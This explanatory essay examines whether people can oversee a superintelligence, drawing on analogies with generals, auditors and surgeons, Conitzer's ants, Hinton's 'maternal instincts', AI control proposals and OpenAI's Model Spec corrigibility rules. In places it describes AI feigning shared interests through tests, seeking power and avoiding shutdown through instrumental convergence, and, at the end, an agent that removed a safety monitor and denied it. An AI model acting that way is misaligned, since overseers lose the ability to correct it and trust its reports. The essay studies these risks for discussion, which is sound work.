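Patients let surgeons operate without asking for a proof, which most of them couldn't follow. They can still refuse the operation, ask another surgeon or sue if it goes badly. LeCun has this kind of arrangement in mind when he compares people and future AI to a professor and cleverer students. On this view, authority doesn't have to rest on greater intelligence, so step 4 of the argument against oversight is wrong, and people might still be in charge of a machine they can't understand.

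### Generals, managers and surgeons

In April 1951 President Harry Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in Korea and wanted to extend the war to China. MacArthur knew far more about war than Truman did. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also professional soldiers, told the Senate that his plan was a mistake. Another general was ready to replace him, and the army followed its orders.

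The legal right to dismiss a general isn't always enough to control him. In August 1973 President Salvador Allende of Chile made Augusto Pinochet head of the army. Nineteen days later Pinochet and the heads of the other armed services overthrew him. Allende could lawfully have dismissed Pinochet on any of those days, but he thought Pinochet was loyal.

Shareholders usually know much less about a company than its managers do. They pay managers partly in shares so that both gain when the share price rises, they rely on auditors to check the accounts, and they elect directors who can dismiss the chief executive. At the energy company Enron, share-based pay gave executives a reason to make profits look larger than they were. The auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

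Patients depend on other doctors in the same way. Ian Paterson, a British breast surgeon, operated on women who didn't need surgery, after exaggerating or inventing their risk of cancer. The women had no way to tell. Some colleagues had raised concerns about his operations by 2003, but he kept operating until 2011, and a court didn't convict him until 2017.

As with the space shuttle, the less expert side in each case needed both other experts who could judge the work and the power to act on what those experts said. Truman had both, but Enron's auditor failed the shareholders, and Paterson's hospitals were slow to act on good warnings.

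### Which safeguards would still work

Shared interests are much of the reason people can trust others who are more capable than they are. A general lives in the country he defends, and a surgeon will some day be a patient. A superintelligence would share people's interests only if its developers managed to train it to, and one that only pretended to share them might look the same in every test as one that did.

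One company's AI system could still check the work of a rival company's system. Copies of the same model would be poor checks on each other because they would tend to make the same mistakes. The people in charge would also have to understand the systems' disagreements well enough to take a side, which the experiments on debate are meant to make possible.

The law deters people partly by making crime a bad bet. Suppose a manager with no conscience could steal an amount G and keep it if nobody found out, but would lose L if somebody did. If the chance of getting caught is p, stealing pays on average when

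(1 − p) × G > p × L

A thief who could steal $1 million but would lose $4 million if caught comes out ahead on average only if the chance of getting caught is below 20%. If a more capable thief could take $100 million with a 1% chance of getting caught, only a loss of more than $9.9 billion would deter the theft. Courts can still fine the company that runs an AI system and imprison its executives, which gives them a reason to be careful, but these penalties won't deter the system itself unless it cares what happens to the company or its executives.

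The power to dismiss looks stronger over machines than over people. A developer can delete a model, go back to last year's version, or test a thousand copies with the same temptation, and no president could do that with a general. But this power shrinks as people come to depend on the system. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to reinstate him. A government that ran its hospitals, power grid and army on one AI system would have much the same difficulty removing it.

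For a while, people could still use rival AI systems to check one another and keep the power to dismiss any of them, if they maintain several independent systems and avoid depending on any one. Ensuring that AI systems share people's interests would require a technical success that nobody can yet confirm.

### Capability and power

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes a 2025 essay in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that what matters is power, "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than relative intelligence. By this definition, a highly intelligent system has very little power if it has no money, no laboratory and no permission to send email.

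The history of the atomic bomb supports them. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 other scientists from the project petitioned Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The scientists understood the weapon far better than Truman did, but he apparently never saw their petition.

In a later post on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. They think limits should be there, so that the system can't remove them by improving its own design. They also think people can control AI without first giving it human values, and that such control doesn't look particularly hard. Their methods include audits before release, monitoring during use, and the security rule of least privilege, which gives each program only the access its job requires. For example,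 a program that schedules surgeries would have access to the hospital's calendar but not its payroll.

In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish thinks a diagram in Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay captures the main disagreement. The diagram shows two routes from capability to loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop capable systems from becoming powerful. People who expect superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can do this, so they try to make sure that a powerful system's goals would match people's.

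The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replies that people will hand over the power themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor point to hospitals and courts, which adopt complex software decades late because mistakes can do so much harm. But the project thinks the boldest users, rather than the most careful institutions, will determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their hospitals, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. Asking for advice is far from giving up control, since a doctor can ignore what she reads, but it is how an adviser starts to gain influence.

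A system might also seek power without anyone offering it. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne raise the problem of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same things to achieve them. Extra computers would help both a system whose goal is to cure malaria and one whose goal is to win at chess, and neither can succeed if someone switches it off.

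The AI Futures Project thinks control works best while AI is near the human level, and in its scenario even a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. It compares later systems to a hostile intelligence agency. Ordinary computer security can assume that a spam filter isn't working against its users, but a spy agency has to worry about the loyalty of its own staff, because even the best password gives no protection if someone who knows it works for the enemy.

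Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability doesn't turn into power by itself. Szilard couldn't use the bomb because the army owned the factories, the aircraft and the uranium. Limiting an AI's access is therefore a good way to intervene, but the limits may not last. Somebody has to keep enforcing them, and a company whose rival gives its AI more access will feel pressure to do the same.

### Ants with human servants

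The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer doubts that people would know what to ask of a superintelligence, even if they controlled it completely. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he imagines that ants have somehow obtained the obedience of humans. He tells the story in seven short memoirs by the human servants, each of whom works under different instructions.

| What the humans may do | What happens |
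|---|---|
| Tasks the ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | The humans never study disease, and colonies die of one |
| Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing anteaters near a colony | They farm anteaters and release them beside colonies in order to kill them |
| Study anything, but act only as before | They identify the fungus that is killing the ants and do nothing about it |
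| Inform the ants, but never act | They can tell the ants where food is, but can't explain infection |
| Act on what they learn, but only in ways ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away, but can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse |
| Anything that leaves the anthills as they are | They spread through the galaxy to protect the ants, who never learn what a planet is |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood | A council argues over what that is, then sends some ants travelling at close to the speed of light |

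Every restriction that prevents one bad outcome also rules out something the ants needed. For instance, the rule that humans may act only in ways the ants recognise should end anteater farms, but it also forbids the drug. Removing the restrictions and asking what the ants would want doesn't settle the matter either. An ant that understood relativity would hardly be an ant any more, so the question may not have an answer.

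Conitzer suggests that aligning a superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that to do it really well, people might have to solve all the other problems of philosophy too. The term is an analogy with computer science, where "complete" problems are the hardest in their class. For example, if a machine offers to copy a dying woman's brain into a computer, she can understand the offer and still not know whether it would save her life. That depends on whether the copy would be her, and philosophers have argued about questions like that for centuries.

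The analogy, like the cricket comparison, assumes that people would compare to a superintelligence as ants compare to people. Conitzer accepts this for the sake of argument. He considers whether humans could, with effort, learn to understand anything that matters, but he isn't confident that they could, because people still find quantum physics very hard to grasp intuitively after a century. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who don't understand quantum physics can still decide sensibly whether to have laser eye surgery, as long as they know what it will do to them and how often it goes wrong.

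Unlike ants, people can also give open-ended instructions, such as "keep us healthy, and ask before you change anything we care about". Such an instruction leaves a lot to the machine's interpretation, as Conitzer's council shows, but a superintelligence could ask people questions, which the council could not do with the ants.

Conitzer also thinks many researchers have a more modest AI in mind, such as one that surpasses people in speed or engineering but has no ideas they couldn't understand. Methods that wouldn't work for his ants might work well for that kind of AI, and it could be dangerous enough to need them.

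### The mother and the baby

Geoffrey Hinton uses a more hopeful comparison. He told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that a baby controlling its mother was the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. According to Lichtenberg, Hinton proposed that companies give AI "maternal instincts" so that it would want to protect people instead of gaining power over them.

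A baby has a great deal of influence over its mother, but it doesn't oversee her. It gets its way by crying, which works because she can hardly bear the sound and wants the baby to thrive. It doesn't judge her decisions, and if she takes it to be vaccinated, it gets the injection even though it screams.

Conitzer assumes that the humans obey the ants and asks whether the ants could ever give good enough orders. Hinton assumes that the mother cares about her baby, so the baby's orders don't need to be good. A baby knows no more about infection than an ant does, but its mother gives it antibiotics. The ants could have received their antifungal drug in the same way if they had let the humans decide what was good for them. Conitzer excludes this because he defines alignment as humans doing what the ants want, as expressed in the ants' own concepts.

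Hinton's picture also depends on why mothers care for their babies. Over millions of years, babies whose mothers neglected them were more likely to die, so the tendency to care spread. A mother was also once a baby herself and knows roughly what babies need. Her authority is temporary because children grow up and make their own decisions, but people governed by a superintelligence would have no prospect of outgrowing its authority.

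### What people who accept the argument propose

If oversight of a superintelligence must fail, an obvious response is not to build one. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry signed it. If a ban proves unnecessary, governments can lift it, but they may be unable to recall a dangerous superintelligence.

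Enforcement is the main difficulty. Suppose governments forbid training runs above a certain amount of computing power. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, then in five years a developer could get the forbidden result with 1/243 of the original amount. The limit would have to keep falling, and would eventually restrict ordinary research. On the other hand, few factories can make the most advanced chips, and an imperfect ban can still achieve a lot. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. If superintelligence could have cured diseases, a long delay would also leave people suffering from them in the meantime.

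Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who wrote *Keep The Future Human* and runs the Future of Life Institute, thinks the danger from AI comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. AlphaFold is highly intelligent in one domain, and a driverless car is also autonomous, but neither is general. Aguirre would let developers build systems with one or two of these properties, but would use licensing, strict legal liability and limits on computing power to keep them from strongly combining all three. People would then get new medicines and good advice from machines they could still direct.

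Unfortunately, the three are easy to combine. A general model that only answers questions becomes an agent once somebody writes a short program that carries out its answers and reports the results to it. Companies have a strong incentive to write that program, because customers pay more for a system that does a job than for one that explains how to do it. Limiting a system to advice might also make it less useful if some of the best advice is impossible to explain, as Conitzer's ant example illustrates.

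Hinton would rather change the machines' goals. He compares this to raising a child, and asks whether anyone would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers. Lichtenberg also reports Hinton's view that someone who cared about humanity's future would try many ways of developing better beings, while someone who wanted a trillion dollars quickly would just build a huge computer. Competition between companies therefore favours intelligence over kindness. Cappelen and colleagues are also doubtful, because they find the record of existing alignment techniques uninspiring. Even if the training worked, a machine that cared for people as a mother does might overrule them for their own good.

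Other researchers want to use AI to oversee AI, in chains like those Engels and colleagues modelled, because only another machine could read as fast as a superintelligence writes. Early systems in the chain could perhaps also do much of the research on how to align their successors. But the overseers must themselves be trustworthy, and a fault that one generation misses could pass to all the later ones. Conitzer adds that an AI system just below superintelligence would probably understand a superintelligence's perspective about as little as people do, though he still thinks its help might be worth having.

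A few people would accept AI replacing humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec described future machines in 1988 as humanity's "mind children", and Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has argued that people should plan for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it. Parents don't expect to control their grown children, and a civilisation of machines might achieve far more than humans could. But children inherit a great deal from their parents, while a superintelligence might inherit nothing that people value, and might not have experiences at all. Replacement would also affect everyone, and hardly anyone has agreed to it. In a footnote, Conitzer asks readers to imagine that the morally right thing were to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a particular kind of lizard. Many people would refuse, even if they could find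 no mistake in the argument for it.

### The Model Spec on human oversight

The companies building the most capable systems mostly intend to keep people in charge. OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec that sets out how its GPT models should behave, and released a new version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight".

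日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) describes a separate principle on oversight in the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec. GPT must remain "corrigible", meaning open to correction. It must treat its judgement as fallible even when it is confident, and must not put that judgement above the legitimate decisions of those responsible for governing it. It has to cooperate when authorised people monitor, evaluate, correct, replace or shut down a model, and stop work when they tell it to. It may not, directly or indirectly, hide or falsify relevant information, obstruct a correction or evade monitoring. The same rules cover human control of future models. If GPT disagrees with a decision or notices signs of dangerous behaviour, it should say so through proper channels where they exist.

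OpenAI gave this principle the highest rank, so no user or outside developer can override it. The August version already said that models shouldn't aim to avoid being shut down, but according to 日本時事新聞 it had no separate section requiring them to cooperate with oversight. The new version also says that GPT should normally treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task looks like a test. If models behave the same way in tests and in real use, tests better show how safe they are. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the section on oversight but wonders why this rule covers only side effects and not all effects.

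The Spec also tries to avoid the failures of both the ants' servants and the mother. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it warns that a model that follows instructions only literally will be least useful in situations its users didn't anticipate. But it says a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency. GPT may therefore point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it mustn't treat its prediction of what the user will decide as the user's decision.

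Corrigibility would protect people from a machine that was mistaken about its own goals. It would do less to protect them from whoever is entitled to correct the machine, which in practice is mainly OpenAI. The Spec does forbid some uses outright, such as mass surveillance and developing weapons of mass destruction. Being able to shut a system down also helps only if somebody notices that it should be shut down. A superintelligence could follow every rule in the Spec while doing work that no one understood well enough to object to.

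Models may not follow the rules they are given. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before the new version came out, the company said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.
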